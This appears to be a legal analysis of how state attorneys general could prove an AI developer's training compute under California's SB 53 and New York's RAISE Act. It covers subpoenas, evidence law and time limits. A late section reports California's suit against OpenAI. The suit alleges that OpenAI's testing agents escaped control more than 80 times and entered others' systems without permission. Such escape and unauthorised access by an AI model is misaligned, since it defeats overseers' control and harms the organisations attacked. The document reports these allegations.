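Affiliates and middlemen can hide a developer's connection to the computing power it uses, even when nobody intends to deceive. A parent company may sign the cloud contract for its AI laboratory, and a cloud provider may rent some of its chips from a smaller company whose invoices name only the provider. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that apparently separate cloud customers might all be working for one developer. An attorney general can't investigate every customer of every provider, so the practical course is to demand the developer's payment ledger and a sworn list of every company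 that supplied it with computing power, including through affiliates, and then compare the list with the providers' answers.

Neither act's counting rule mentions where the computation took place, so operations performed abroad count the same as those performed in the United States. Evidence held abroad is harder to obtain, because an attorney general's subpoena has no force there. If an American cloud company owns the foreign data centre through a subsidiary, the state can subpoena the parent and argue that it controls the subsidiary's records. If a foreign company owns the data centre, the best source is probably the developer, which will have kept the invoices for its accounts and taxes.

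### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal privacy law, may limit what a cloud provider can hand over. Congress passed it mainly to protect emails and other data that people leave with outside companies. It applies to state agencies as well as federal ones, because it defines "governmental entity" to include a department or agency of any state (OpenJurist's *18 USC 2711*).

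The act covers any "remote computing service", which the U.S. Code defines as providing "computer storage or processing services" to the public by means of an electronic communications system. Renting out chips over the internet fits that definition well. It's less clear whether the act covers a provider that builds a whole data centre for one developer. The state could argue that the provider isn't serving the public, because it offers that site to nobody else. The provider would answer that it sells computing to anyone who can pay, and that this is just a very large order. The act almost certainly doesn't cover chip sellers, landlords who supply only space and power, or utilities, because none of them stores or processes the developer's data.

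If the act covers the provider, the state's access depends on the kind of record. Section 2703 (*Required disclosure of customer communications or records*) lets an agency use an administrative subpoena to get a short list of basic facts about a customer. For other records about the customer, the agency needs a warrant, a special court order or the customer's consent, except in telemarketing fraud cases. The court order requires records relevant to "an ongoing criminal investigation", and a warrant requires evidence of a crime. Failing to publish a safety framework carries only a civil penalty, so the state would need the customer's consent to get most of the useful records.

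| Record | Available by civil subpoena from a covered provider? |
|---|---|
| Customer's name, start date and bank account | Yes, the act lists them |
| Kind of chips rented | Probably, as "types of service utilized" |
| Number of chips and hours | Arguable, as "records of session times and durations" |
| Amount billed | Arguable, since the act lists only the "means and source of payment" |
| Utilization, power and network logs | Probably not without the customer's consent |
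| Code, training data and weights | Not safely, because they may count as the contents of communications |

The most important argument is over the number of chips and hours. The state would say that a cluster rental is a session with a start, an end and a type of service. A provider could reply that the phrase appears beside telephone connection records and refers to when a customer logged on, not how much computing it bought. The provider's reading of "session" is more natural, but a description of the type of service used means little without the number of chips, so a court could accept either side's argument.

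*Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2024) might help a state avoid the act altogether, though probably not in this kind of case. A murder defendant sought social media records from Snap and Meta, and the California Court of Appeal held that the act didn't apply because both companies can access their customers' data and use it for their own business. Cloud providers generally promise not to look at customers' data except to run the service or obey the law, so the same reasoning suggests that the act does apply to them. EFF, a digital rights group, urged the California Supreme Court to overrule the decision, which is another reason not to rely on it.

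The simplest way to avoid the act's restrictions is to get the records through the developer. Section 2703 doesn't stop a customer from handing over its own records, and cloud customers can usually download their usage reports. An attorney general can subpoena those reports from the developer, or ask it to sign a consent form so that the provider can send them directly. Getting them from the provider is better because the developer never handles the evidence. A developer that refuses to sign hasn't admitted anything, but it will find it harder to object that the state relied on estimates.

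Under section 2703(f) of the act, a covered provider must preserve records for 90 days at an agency's request, and for another 90 if the agency renews the request. The agency doesn't need a subpoena first. Providers may not keep detailed telemetry for long, so the state should send this request before it does anything else. The state can add in the request that it doesn't concede that the act applies.

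The state doesn't have to tell the developer when it subpoenas these records, but the provider may tell it, because cloud contracts often promise customers notice of legal demands unless the law forbids it. A court can order the provider not to tell the customer under section 2705 if, for example, there is a real danger that the customer would destroy evidence.

### California's own privacy statute

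California has a stricter law for its own agencies, the California Electronic Communications Privacy Act (CalECPA), which generally bars them from compelling a service provider to produce electronic communication information without a warrant. But it allows a subpoena if the agency isn't investigating a crime and no other state or federal law forbids the demand, according to the legislative digest in LegiScan's *Bill Text*. A civil investigation under SB 53 should qualify, so CalECPA probably adds little to the federal limits.

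If the state also suspects a crime, such as forged records, the federal act gives criminal investigators access to more records, but CalECPA no longer lets the state use a subpoena. An attorney general would be wise to keep the civil inquiry separate and have criminal investigators obtain their own warrant.

A proposed California reform would change little for a compute case. *State and Local Agency Access to Electronic Communications* (California Law Revision Commission, 2025) recommends that an agency notify the customer when it subpoenas a communications provider, and that the provider wait at least ten days before handing over the records. An earlier version stalled in the legislature in 2024 after the state's Department of Justice raised concerns. The new version exempts pretrial investigations, and a commission memo confirms that the exemption covers subpoenas under section 11180, the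 power the attorney general would use here.

### Companies in other states

California's attorney general can serve NVIDIA and Google in California, but Amazon and Microsoft have their headquarters in Washington State, and a data centre's landlord or utility may be anywhere. New York's attorney general has to seek most of these records from outside the state.

A state can enforce a subpoena only against a company over which its courts have jurisdiction. Large cloud providers do business in California and New York and have agents there to receive legal papers, but that may not be enough to establish jurisdiction. New York's highest court held in *Aybar v. Aybar* (2021) that a company doesn't consent to general jurisdiction in New York merely by registering to do business there. The attorney general would have a stronger argument if the provider's business in the state were connected to the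 case. For example, if a San Francisco developer signed the cloud contract in California and its engineers ran the cluster from there, the provider was serving a California customer, wherever the chips were. A small Indiana utility with no California customers would have a much stronger objection to a California subpoena.

Nearly every state has adopted a uniform law for obtaining evidence from other states in civil cases. A lawyer gives the original subpoena to a court clerk in the witness's state, and the clerk issues a local one. The law applies to subpoenas issued under a court's authority, so an attorney general who hasn't sued yet probably can't use it.

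The state should subpoena cloud providers before it sues. The Stored Communications Act lets agencies obtain basic customer records with an administrative, grand jury or trial subpoena, but does not list the discovery subpoenas that lawyers use to collect evidence before trial. EFF's *Privacy* cites *FTC v. Netscape* (2000) for the rule that a civil discovery subpoena can't obtain the contents of communications, and a provider could make a similar argument about customer records. For a distant landlord or utility, which the federal act doesn't cover, the state may find it easier to seek records after suing.

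Many companies will cooperate without contesting jurisdiction if the state keeps its demand narrow and promises confidentiality. A large provider has little to gain from a lawsuit over a few months of invoices. A California law that bars providers there from answering some out-of-state subpoenas should pose little problem for New York. Public.Law's *Penal Code section 1546.5* limits the ban to investigations of certain "prohibited violations", which have no apparent connection to AI compute.

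### The customer checks in SB 1047

California's legislature once tried to make cluster operators collect some of this information in advance. The vetoed SB 1047 would have imposed checks on customers who used enough computing power to train a model the bill covered. In the June 2024 version, described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the operator had to:

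- identify the customer and its business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- keep the internet addresses that the customer used to reach the cluster, with dates and times
- keep these records for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request
- be able to shut down the computing power used to train a covered model.

SB 53 contains none of these duties. The second would have been the most valuable in a dispute about the threshold, because it would have required the operator to ask about the developer's plans beforehand. A developer that told its provider it was planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations would struggle to claim later that it never intended to cross the threshold.

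The checks would have missed some clusters large enough to reach the training threshold. The bill defined a computing cluster as one with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, which is about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit speed or 51,000 at 8-bit speed. A cluster of 50,000 H100s would have fallen just short of the lower figure, although it could reach the training threshold in about two months at 40% utilization. If the Stored Communications Act covers cluster operators, the attorney general might also have needed a subpoena, because the federal act requires one even for basic customer records. The list also leaves out GPU-hours, so the state would still have needed the operator's billing records to calculate the total compute used.

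## Proving the estimate in court

At trial, the attorney general has to persuade a judge or jury that the developer used more than 10^26 operations. If the developer's logs are complete, the two sides' experts should agree on the arithmetic to within a few percent, and the dispute will mostly be about which operations count. If the logs are missing, the state has to rely on an estimate whose range may extend both above and below the threshold.

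### The burden and standard of proof

Neither act sets a standard of proof for penalty suits. Under the default rule in California's Evidence Code, a party must prove each fact essential to its claim by a preponderance of the evidence unless another law requires more. The state therefore has to show that the developer more likely than not crossed the threshold, and the developer wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. The California Court of Appeal confirmed in *P. v. First Fed. Credit Corp* (2002) that this standard applies when prosecutors seek civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, California's general statute against unlawful business practices.

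A developer would have difficulty arguing that a penalty under SB 53 is a punishment and so requires stronger proof. The law's whistleblower section requires a developer to justify a dismissal by clear and convincing evidence, so the legislature knew how to set a higher standard. The developer could point out that SB 53, unlike California's *Financial Code section 5310*, doesn't expressly let the attorney general prove a penalty case by a preponderance of the evidence, but the default rule sets the same standard without that wording.

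New York's usual civil standard is also a preponderance. Its courts require clear and convincing evidence for some claims, such as fraud, but a missing document isn't fraud. Under the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, after notice and a hearing, DIGIT can also fine a developer $1,000 for each day it operates without a required disclosure statement. Judges who review an agency's findings after a hearing normally ask only whether substantial evidence supports them, a standard that is easier for the state to meet. But a full year of fines would total only $365,000, and DIGIT would still have to find that the developer had crossed the threshold.

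The state might ask a California judge to shift the burden of proof to the developer, since the developer has the records. In *First Federal*, the court quoted an earlier decision allowing this "in exceptional cases where the effectuation of public policy requires it". In that earlier case, though, the state had already proved that San Francisco discharged pollutants, and San Francisco then had to show that the penalty should be below the maximum. The rule therefore probably helps an attorney general only after the state has proved that the developer crossed the threshold.

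The rule could matter a good deal at that point, because the developer may have to produce any evidence that would reduce the penalty. In *First Federal*, a lender and two individuals had misled borrowers. The trial judge found 700 violations, which carried a maximum penalty of $1.75 million, but imposed $200,000 after considering the defendants' finances.

It's unclear whether a jury would hear an SB 53 case. Defendants in Unfair Competition Law cases have no right to a jury, but prosecutors in those cases can seek injunctions and restitution as well as money penalties, and judges traditionally decide injunctions and restitution alone. SB 53 provides only for a money penalty, so a developer would have a better argument for a jury.

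### A range that straddles the threshold

The hypothetical developer that left reinforcement learning out of its count crossed the threshold if its chips averaged more than about 21.8% utilization in that stage. If the state's expert testifies that utilization was between 20% and 30%, with every value equally likely, the probability that the developer crossed is about 82%, because about 8.2 of the range's 10 percentage points lie above 21.8%.

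The developer's expert could reverse the result by changing one end of the utilization range. If utilization could have been anywhere from 10% to 30%, the probability falls to about 41%, and the state loses. The developer would have good grounds for this change, since average utilization during reinforcement learning could realistically be as low as 11%.

Outside analysts usually give a central estimate and a margin of error. Suppose an analyst estimates 1.04 × 10^26 operations, with a 90% interval of a factor of two either way, or 5.2 × 10^25 to 2.08 × 10^26. The usual way to turn this into a probability is to assume that the logarithm of the true total follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The calculation has three steps:

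1. In a normal distribution, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the center, so one standard deviation here is ln 2 ÷ 1.645, or about 0.42.
2. The estimate is above the threshold by ln 1.04, or about 0.039, which is 0.093 standard deviations.
3. The probability that the true total is above the threshold is therefore about 54%.

If the estimate were 2 × 10^26 with the same margin, the threshold would be the bottom of the interval, and the probability would be 95%. The table repeats the calculation for the wider margins that Epoch AI gives its "confident" estimates (a factor of 3) and "likely" estimates (a factor of 10).

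| Central estimate | Within a factor of 2 | Within a factor of 3 | Within a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 × 10^26 | 54% | 52% | 51% |
| 2 × 10^26 | 95% | 85% | 69% |
| 5 × 10^26 | Over 99% | 99% | 87% |

As the top row shows, the probability stays above 50% as long as the central figure is above the threshold, however poor the estimate is. If a preponderance meant only a probability above 50%, a state could win with an estimate that might be wrong by a factor of ten.

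### Why a probability above 50% may not be enough

The state would reply that a 54% probability is enough. California's standard jury instruction requires only that a fact be more likely true than not true, without specifying a margin. If a judge has no better evidence, ruling for the side with a 54% chance of being right will produce fewer wrong decisions than ruling for the other side.

Courts have often resisted this reasoning when the probability comes from general statistics. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave a well-known example in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. If the organizer sues one spectator at random, the probability that this person didn't pay is 50.1%, yet few people think the organizer should win. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a woman's car off the road at night, and she sued the only company licensed to run buses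 on that street. Massachusetts's highest court ruled against her because it wasn't enough that the mathematical chances somewhat favored her claim. That decision doesn't bind judges in California or New York, but a developer would cite it.

In *People v. Collins* (1968), the California Supreme Court reversed a robbery conviction partly because the prosecution had offered no evidence for the probabilities it used. The prosecutor had asked a mathematician to multiply assumed frequencies for traits such as a mustache and a partly yellow car, and then argued that only one couple in 12 million would match the robbers. *Collins* was a criminal case, but a developer could raise the same objection to an expert who assumes that every utilization between 20% and 30% is equally likely.

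A compute estimate is usually better evidence than the rodeo statistics, because most of its inputs describe what this developer did. Invoices show the number of chips, and the scheduler's records show the dates. Utilization is the exception if the expert took it from other companies' training runs. Even a little data from the disputed run would help. If one week of chip readings survives and shows 26% utilization, the state can argue that the other weeks were similar, and the developer would need to explain why they weren't.

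A judge would probably reject a 54% estimate built on industry averages. An 82% estimate should be enough if evidence from the run itself supports the 20% to 30% range. The judge's response to the 95% estimate is harder to predict if the estimate comes entirely from outside analysts, because the judge may ask why the state had to rely on them.

These probabilities should cover only facts. Whether private synthetic data counts toward the threshold is a question of law, which the judge answers yes or no. An expert who thinks there is a 40% chance that the judge will exclude the synthetic data shouldn't discount it by 40%.

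### Expert evidence in California

A California judge first decides whether the expert may testify. In the leading case, *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California*, the Supreme Court of California (2012) told trial judges to exclude an expert's opinion when it relies on material that experts can't reasonably use, when the material it relies on doesn't support its reasoning, or when it is speculative.

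Sargon, a small maker of dental implants, said the University of Southern California had ruined a clinical study of its product. Sargon's expert estimated the company's lost profits by comparing it with six much larger companies. Sargon had about $1.8 million in revenue, and Astra Tech, one of the six, had about ten times as much. The appeals court thought Astra Tech was similar enough for a fair comparison, but the California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the estimate.

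A developer would make the same objection to borrowed utilization figures. The 25% average from Pedersen and colleagues, for example, came from ordinary training jobs, not reinforcement learning. *Sargon* repeats an official comment that an expert may not rely on comparing things that aren't reasonably comparable. It also quotes a federal judge's warning about figures that give "a delusive impression of exactness". An expert who assumes 25% utilization and then reports a total to three digits, such as 1.04 × 10^26 operations, invites that criticism.

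The state can also cite *Sargon*, in which the court warned judges not to choose between competing experts or resolve scientific controversies, and said the goal is to exclude only "clearly invalid and unreliable" opinions. The two standard formulas don't fit that description, since the European Commission recommends them to developers and engineers use the same arithmetic to plan training runs. If one expert assumes 20% and another assumes 25%, the state would argue that cross-examination is the right way to test those assumptions.

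The expert should also be as careful in court as in professional work, a standard in *Sargon* that comes from the US Supreme Court. An analyst who would publish a range of 6 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26 shouldn't testify to a single number.

California has an additional test for new scientific techniques, which *Sargon* left in place. Under the Supreme Court of California's *People v. Kelly* (1976), the party offering such a technique must show that:

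- scientists in the field generally accept it as reliable
- the witness is a qualified expert
- the witness followed correct scientific procedures in this case.

*Kelly* concerned voiceprint analysis, in which an examiner compares graphs of two recorded voices. The prosecution's only witness on its reliability was a police lieutenant who ran a voice identification unit. The court held that he wasn't qualified to speak for the scientific community and reversed the conviction. Kelly had been tried without a jury, so an attorney general can't assume that the test applies only in jury trials.

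The state would argue that multiplying chips by hours isn't a new scientific technique, so *Kelly* doesn't apply. It could cite *Roberti v. Andy's Termite & Pest Control, Inc* (2003), in which the court held that an expert's opinion about the cause of a boy's autism didn't have to pass the *Kelly* test. The developer could answer that courts have applied *Kelly* to calculations. In *People v. Soto* (1999), the California Supreme Court applied *Kelly* to a rule for calculating the odds of a chance DNA match, and accepted the rule only after new research had settled a dispute among population geneticists. In *People v. Venegas*, another case before that court, a conviction was overturned because of a problem with the procedures for calculating those odds.

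The state has the better argument for the two standard formulas. The DNA calculations depended on a disputed theory about how genes are distributed in human populations. The formula based on model size counts operations the software is designed to perform, and the hardware formula is like calculating electricity use from a machine's wattage and running time.

The developer has the better argument against inferring compute from benchmark scores. That method is recent, few people use it, and its creators call the results fairly speculative. If the state uses the method anyway, it should call a witness who didn't help create it. The California Court of Appeal warned in *People v. Law* (1974) that the people who develop a technique "understandably advocate its reliability".

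### Expert evidence in New York

New York courts apply the general-acceptance test from *Frye v. US* (1923) in both civil and criminal cases, but only to novel scientific evidence (Aguiar, *An Analysis of the Frye Standard*). The argument about whether compute estimation is novel would therefore be much the same as in California.

*Parker v. Mobil Oil* (2006), one of the cases Aguiar cites, is a closer comparison than the voiceprint and DNA cases because it also concerned an unmeasured quantity. Parker, a gas station worker, claimed that years of exposure to benzene in gasoline had caused his leukemia, but nobody had recorded how much benzene he breathed in. New York's Court of Appeals accepted that an expert doesn't always need an exact figure, and could instead estimate exposure with a mathematical model based on Parker's job history, or compare him with people in published studies if the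 comparison was specific enough. Parker still lost because his experts had described his exposure only in general terms.

The state could argue that chips, dates and utilization are equivalent to the worker's job history. But *Parker* also requires a specific comparison, so an expert who takes a utilization figure from another training run would have to show that the run used a similar chip, number format, cluster size and division of work between generating text and training.

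New York's judges also distrust methods that only one organization uses. In *People v. Williams* (2020), the Court of Appeals held that a trial judge should have examined a DNA program more closely before admitting its results. The city laboratory that developed the program was its only user and kept the details private. An attorney general's expert should therefore publish the formula and give the AI developer a working copy of the spreadsheet.

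| Evidence | Objection to expect | Likely ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Formula based on parameters and tokens, using the developer's logs | Disputed inputs | Admit |
| GPU-hours and utilization measured during the run | The dashboard may use a faulty formula | Admit |
| GPU-hours and utilization from other companies | The runs aren't comparable | Could go either way |
| A classifier that labels a cluster's work as training | Researchers tested it on much smaller systems | Probably exclude without new tests |
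| Benchmark scores | Speculative, and biased against newer models | Probably exclude |

A judge can admit evidence without believing it. In the third row's case, the state's expert might be allowed to testify and the state might still lose.

### Missing records

The developer may have no compute records to produce, because neither act requires it to keep any. The only retention rule in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers information that a developer redacts from documents it publishes under the act, which it must keep for five years. The RAISE Act has the same rule. A developer that considers itself below the threshold publishes nothing under either act, so neither rule applies to it.

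The vetoed SB 1047 would have gone somewhat further. The version summarized by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection required a developer to keep its full safety protocol for as long as the model was available plus five years, but that requirement wouldn't have covered the cluster's logs.

European law may preserve some of the evidence. An American developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU normally has to appoint a representative there, who must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the model is released. That documentation should include the developer's own compute total, though it won't include every log.

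Courts can penalize a developer for losing records only if it had a duty to keep them, and that duty normally begins when litigation becomes reasonably foreseeable. In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), a California appeals court explained that this means a lawsuit is probable or likely. California law protects companies that lose electronic data through routine, good-faith deletion, but the court held that this protection doesn't apply once the duty has begun. If a monitoring program deleted utilization data in March and the first preservation letter arrived in August, the state would have to prove that a lawsuit was already reasonably foreseeable in March.

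The developer's claims of confidentiality may help show that it anticipated litigation. In New York, a company can withhold documents that it prepared in anticipation of litigation. If the developer withholds on that ground a February memo about the threshold, it can hardly argue that it didn't anticipate litigation in March.

Under section 413 of California's Evidence Code, a judge or jury may consider a party's failure to explain the evidence against it, and its willful suppression of evidence. Under section 412, they should view weak evidence with distrust if the party offering it could have produced something stronger. If the developer offers a summary spreadsheet but withholds the token logs behind it, the state can cite section 412. But the developer can cite the same section if the attorney general relies on an outside estimate without having asked a court to enforce a subpoena for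 the logs.

California judges can also sanction a developer for misusing discovery, the exchange of evidence after a suit begins. A judge can fine the developer, bar it from offering certain evidence, or treat a disputed fact as established. In the hypothetical case, if the judge treated it as established that reinforcement learning used more than 23 trillion tokens, that would be enough to show that the developer crossed the threshold.

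New York's leading case on lost evidence is *Pegasus Aviation v. Varig Logistica* (2015). Varig Logistica, a Brazilian cargo airline, had lost emails and other data in computer crashes after a company that leased it aircraft sued. The Court of Appeals requires the party seeking sanctions to prove three things:

- The other side controlled the evidence and had a duty to preserve it.
- It destroyed the evidence with a "culpable state of mind", which in New York includes ordinary negligence.
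- The evidence was relevant, in the sense that it could have supported the claim.

The court presumes that destroyed evidence was relevant if the destruction was willful, but the party seeking sanctions must prove relevance if it was only negligent. A state could prove the relevance of token logs fairly easily, because their contents determine the total, but less easily that of a folder of old emails. The court also held that an investment firm with a stake in the airline had enough control over it to share the duty to preserve its data. A developer's parent company might therefore be responsible for logs that a subsidiary deleted.

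An adverse inference, the assumption that lost evidence would have hurt the party that destroyed it, works best when the state is missing one input. Suppose the state can prove that the hypothetical developer used 36 million GPU-hours for reinforcement learning and deleted the token logs after receiving a preservation letter. A judge could infer that the logs would have shown enough tokens to cross the threshold. If the state couldn't prove that the developer did any reinforcement learning, it would need the inference to replace its whole case, and most judges would refuse to draw it.

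### Reconstructing hidden quantities in wage and tax cases

American courts have long dealt with defendants whose records don't show the figure in dispute. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), factory workers sought pay for time spent walking to their benches and preparing for work. Their employer hadn't recorded that time. The US Supreme Court held that workers who had done unpaid work could prove the amount "as a matter of just and reasonable inference". The employer then had to produce precise figures or show that the inference was unreasonable. If it did neither, the court could award approximate damages.

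An attorney general would want the same rule for compute, since the developer would then have to rebut a reasonable estimate with its own logs. The developer has two good answers. First, federal law required the pottery to record its workers' hours, while neither state act requires anyone to record computing operations. Second, the workers had to prove that they had done unpaid work before they could approximate how much, but in a compute case the amount determines whether there was any violation.

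*Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016) weakens the second answer. Workers at a pork plant wanted overtime pay for putting on and taking off protective gear, which the company hadn't recorded. Their expert timed a sample of workers on video and calculated averages. Each worker was entitled to overtime only if the extra minutes brought the week's total above 40 hours, so the averages helped show whether the company owed some workers anything. The US Supreme Court allowed the workers to use them. Justice Thomas argued in dissent that *Mt. Clemens* didn't permit such evidence on an uncertain element of liability. A developer would make the same argument.

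*Tyson* supports using a reasonable average to show that a total crossed a legal threshold, but the developer can still object that the majority emphasized the company's failure to keep records the law required. A California or New York judge could still let an expert use averages without shifting any burden to the developer. The averages would also have to fit the case, and a utilization figure borrowed from another company's cluster may fit less well than the averages in *Tyson*, which came from timing workers in the plant at issue.

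*Holland v. United States* (1954) is the better precedent for the state because it doesn't depend on a failure to keep records. The government accused a married couple of evading income tax but had no direct record of the missing income. It therefore added the growth in their net worth during the year to what they had spent, and compared the total with the income they had reported. The US Supreme Court approved this method for criminal cases, which require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, even when the taxpayer's books look correct.

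The court required several safeguards, each of which has an equivalent in a compute case:

| Safeguard in *Holland* | Equivalent in a compute case |
|---|---|
| Establish the taxpayer's starting wealth with reasonable certainty | Establish how many chips the developer had, and when |
| Check reasonable explanations that the taxpayer offers | Check claims that the chips were idle or serving customers |
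| Show a likely source of taxable income | Show that the unexplained chip time probably went to this model |

The burden of proof stays on the government throughout, but the court observed that once the government has established its case, the defendant "remains quiet at his peril". A developer that did not explain a large block of chip time would be taking a similar risk.

The analogy has one serious weakness. The government in *Holland* was measuring unexplained dollars, and tax law also uses dollars. A compute threshold is measured in operations, so a state that used the *Holland* method to establish GPU-hours would still need evidence of utilization to convert them into operations.

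### How long the state has to sue

SB 53 sets no deadline for penalty suits, so California's general time limits apply. *Code of Civil Procedure section 340* allows one year for a suit based on a statute that imposes "a forfeiture or penalty to the people of this state". That limit very probably applies, because SB 53 imposes a civil penalty that only the attorney general can recover. The three-year limit for liabilities created by statute excludes penalties. The Unfair Competition Law allows four years, but its maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation.

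The one-year period starts when the claim accrues, which is normally the date of the violation. The Supreme Court of California applied a neighboring clause of section 340 to a county and held that the county had sued too late. For SB 53, the starting date probably depends on which document is missing.

| Missing document | When the developer owes it | Likely deadline for the state |
|---|---|---|
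| Transparency report | When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model | One year after that release |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months by default, if it has assessed the risk | One year after each missed date |
| Frontier AI framework | From the day it becomes a large frontier developer | Disputed |

A developer would argue that its failure to publish a framework was a complete violation on the first day the framework was due. If a court agreed, the state would have only until the beginning of January 2027 to sue a company that was already over both thresholds when SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

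The state would answer that the duty continues, because a large frontier developer must keep the framework published and review it at least once a year. In *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), a case about repeated overcharges on a leased copier, California's Supreme Court held that each breach of a recurring duty can start its own limitation period. That would let the attorney general sue later, but only for breaches in the year before the suit. The state's reading seems better, since a developer that still has no framework is still failing to publish one, but an attorney general shouldn't let the case depend on it.

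The discovery rule can also extend the time to sue, by delaying the start of the limitation period until the plaintiff has reason to suspect a wrong. California courts apply it to many private claims. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), however, the US Supreme Court refused to apply it to a federal agency's penalty claims, partly because the agency's job is to investigate violations and it can issue subpoenas to do so. That decision interprets a federal statute, so California judges don't have to follow it, but its reasoning applies well to a state attorney general.

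Even if the discovery rule applied, it might not delay the deadline by much. If Epoch AI had published an estimate of 2 × 10^26 operations for the model, the developer could argue that the attorney general had reason to suspect a violation from the day of publication. If the developer had actively misled investigators about its compute, the state could ask the court to extend the deadline because of fraudulent concealment. Silence alone probably wouldn't be enough, because neither act requires a developer to disclose its total.

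New York gives the state more time. The RAISE Act also sets no deadline, but New York's general limit for statutory penalties is three years. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the earliest claims would expire in early 2030. The attorney general has six years to bring claims under section 63(12) of the Executive Law, but the RAISE Act itself creates its penalties, so the attorney general should plan on three years to collect them.

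## Bringing a case without proving the compute figure

An attorney general who can't prove that a developer used more than 10^26 operations may still be able to sue it under laws that have no compute threshold. Consumer-protection statutes prohibit deceptive practices by any business, and public nuisance law lets a state stop conduct that endangers the community. But neither penalizes a company merely for having no safety framework, so the state has to find something else the developer did wrong.

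### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, after the company gave what he considered inadequate answers to his subpoenas. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials sue to end a public nuisance. Neither the caption nor the opening allegations mention SB 53, and press accounts describe no claim under it.

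A violation of SB 53 could still help support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, because a violation of almost any other law can count as an "unlawful" practice. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies include its published frontier AI framework, the same facts could support a claim under SB 53.

The choice of laws probably had nothing to do with compute, since OpenAI has said that it complies with SB 53 and would struggle to argue that the act doesn't cover it. A more likely reason is that the attack doesn't fit the act well. Under both states' acts, a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also qualify, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

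According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the unfair-competition claim is that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. To prove deception, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. It doesn't have to show that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone relied on the statements or lost money. Bonta therefore compares OpenAI's assurances with its conduct, alleging that it promised strict control and constant oversight but ignored or missed signs over several weeks that its agents had escaped.

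For the nuisance claim, the state has to prove a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. Bonta argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. His best evidence may be OpenAI's admission to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

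The state wants OpenAI to return money it gained unfairly, give up related profits and pay $2,500 per violation, with each defendant paying separately. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named companies, the penalties would total only $400,000. Counting each misleading statement as a violation could produce a far larger total. In a 2022 case about pelvic mesh implants, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson. The penalty was $1,250 per violation, and the total was so large because the company had sent out so many misleading communications.

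An injunction might matter more to OpenAI than the money. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court had ruled on the allegations by early December.

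The suit shows that an attorney general can sue a frontier developer without a compute figure. But Bonta could point to a public attack, an identified victim and OpenAI's own account of events. A developer that only miscounted its training operations may have harmed nobody and said nothing, and the state would then have no similar case.

Other states have used general laws against OpenAI, mostly over harm to users. Florida's suit, filed in June 2026, includes claims for deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

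### False claims to be below the threshold

Suppose a developer announces that its largest model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and the state believes this is false. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't clearly prohibit the statement. Both acts forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages that risk, or how a large developer follows its framework, and a compute total is none of these. The state would have a better argument if the developer had said its model was "too small to be dangerous", which is a statement about risk. But the prohibition applies only to frontier developers, so the state would still have to prove the compute total.

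The Unfair Competition Law and California's False Advertising Law apply to any business, and they may cover a press release about compute even if the developer argues that it isn't advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about Nike's public statements on working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court held that these statements could be commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers. A developer's claim about how it trained its product should also qualify if the intended audience includes customers, but a statement to legislators about whether the threshold is sensible probably wouldn't.

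The state would also have to explain why the false statement matters to buyers. A hospital or bank might choose a supplier partly because the supplier follows the law on catastrophic risk, or might have to check that its suppliers comply with the law. The statement is less likely to matter to someone using a free chatbot to plan a holiday.

Consumer-protection law removes the need to prove that the developer is a "frontier developer", but the state must still prove that its statement was false or misleading. How much that helps depends on the developer's exact words. These statements are invented:

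| Public statement | What the state would have to show | Must it prove more than 10^26 operations? |
|---|---|---|
| "Our model is below 10^26 operations." | The total is above the threshold | Yes |
| "Training took 7.2 × 10^25 operations." | The true total is materially higher | No |
| "An outside firm verified our compute total." | Nobody did | No |
| "SB 53 doesn't apply to us." | The company is covered, or didn't believe its own statement | Usually |
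| "We test every model for dangerous abilities before release." | It skipped the tests for at least one model | No |

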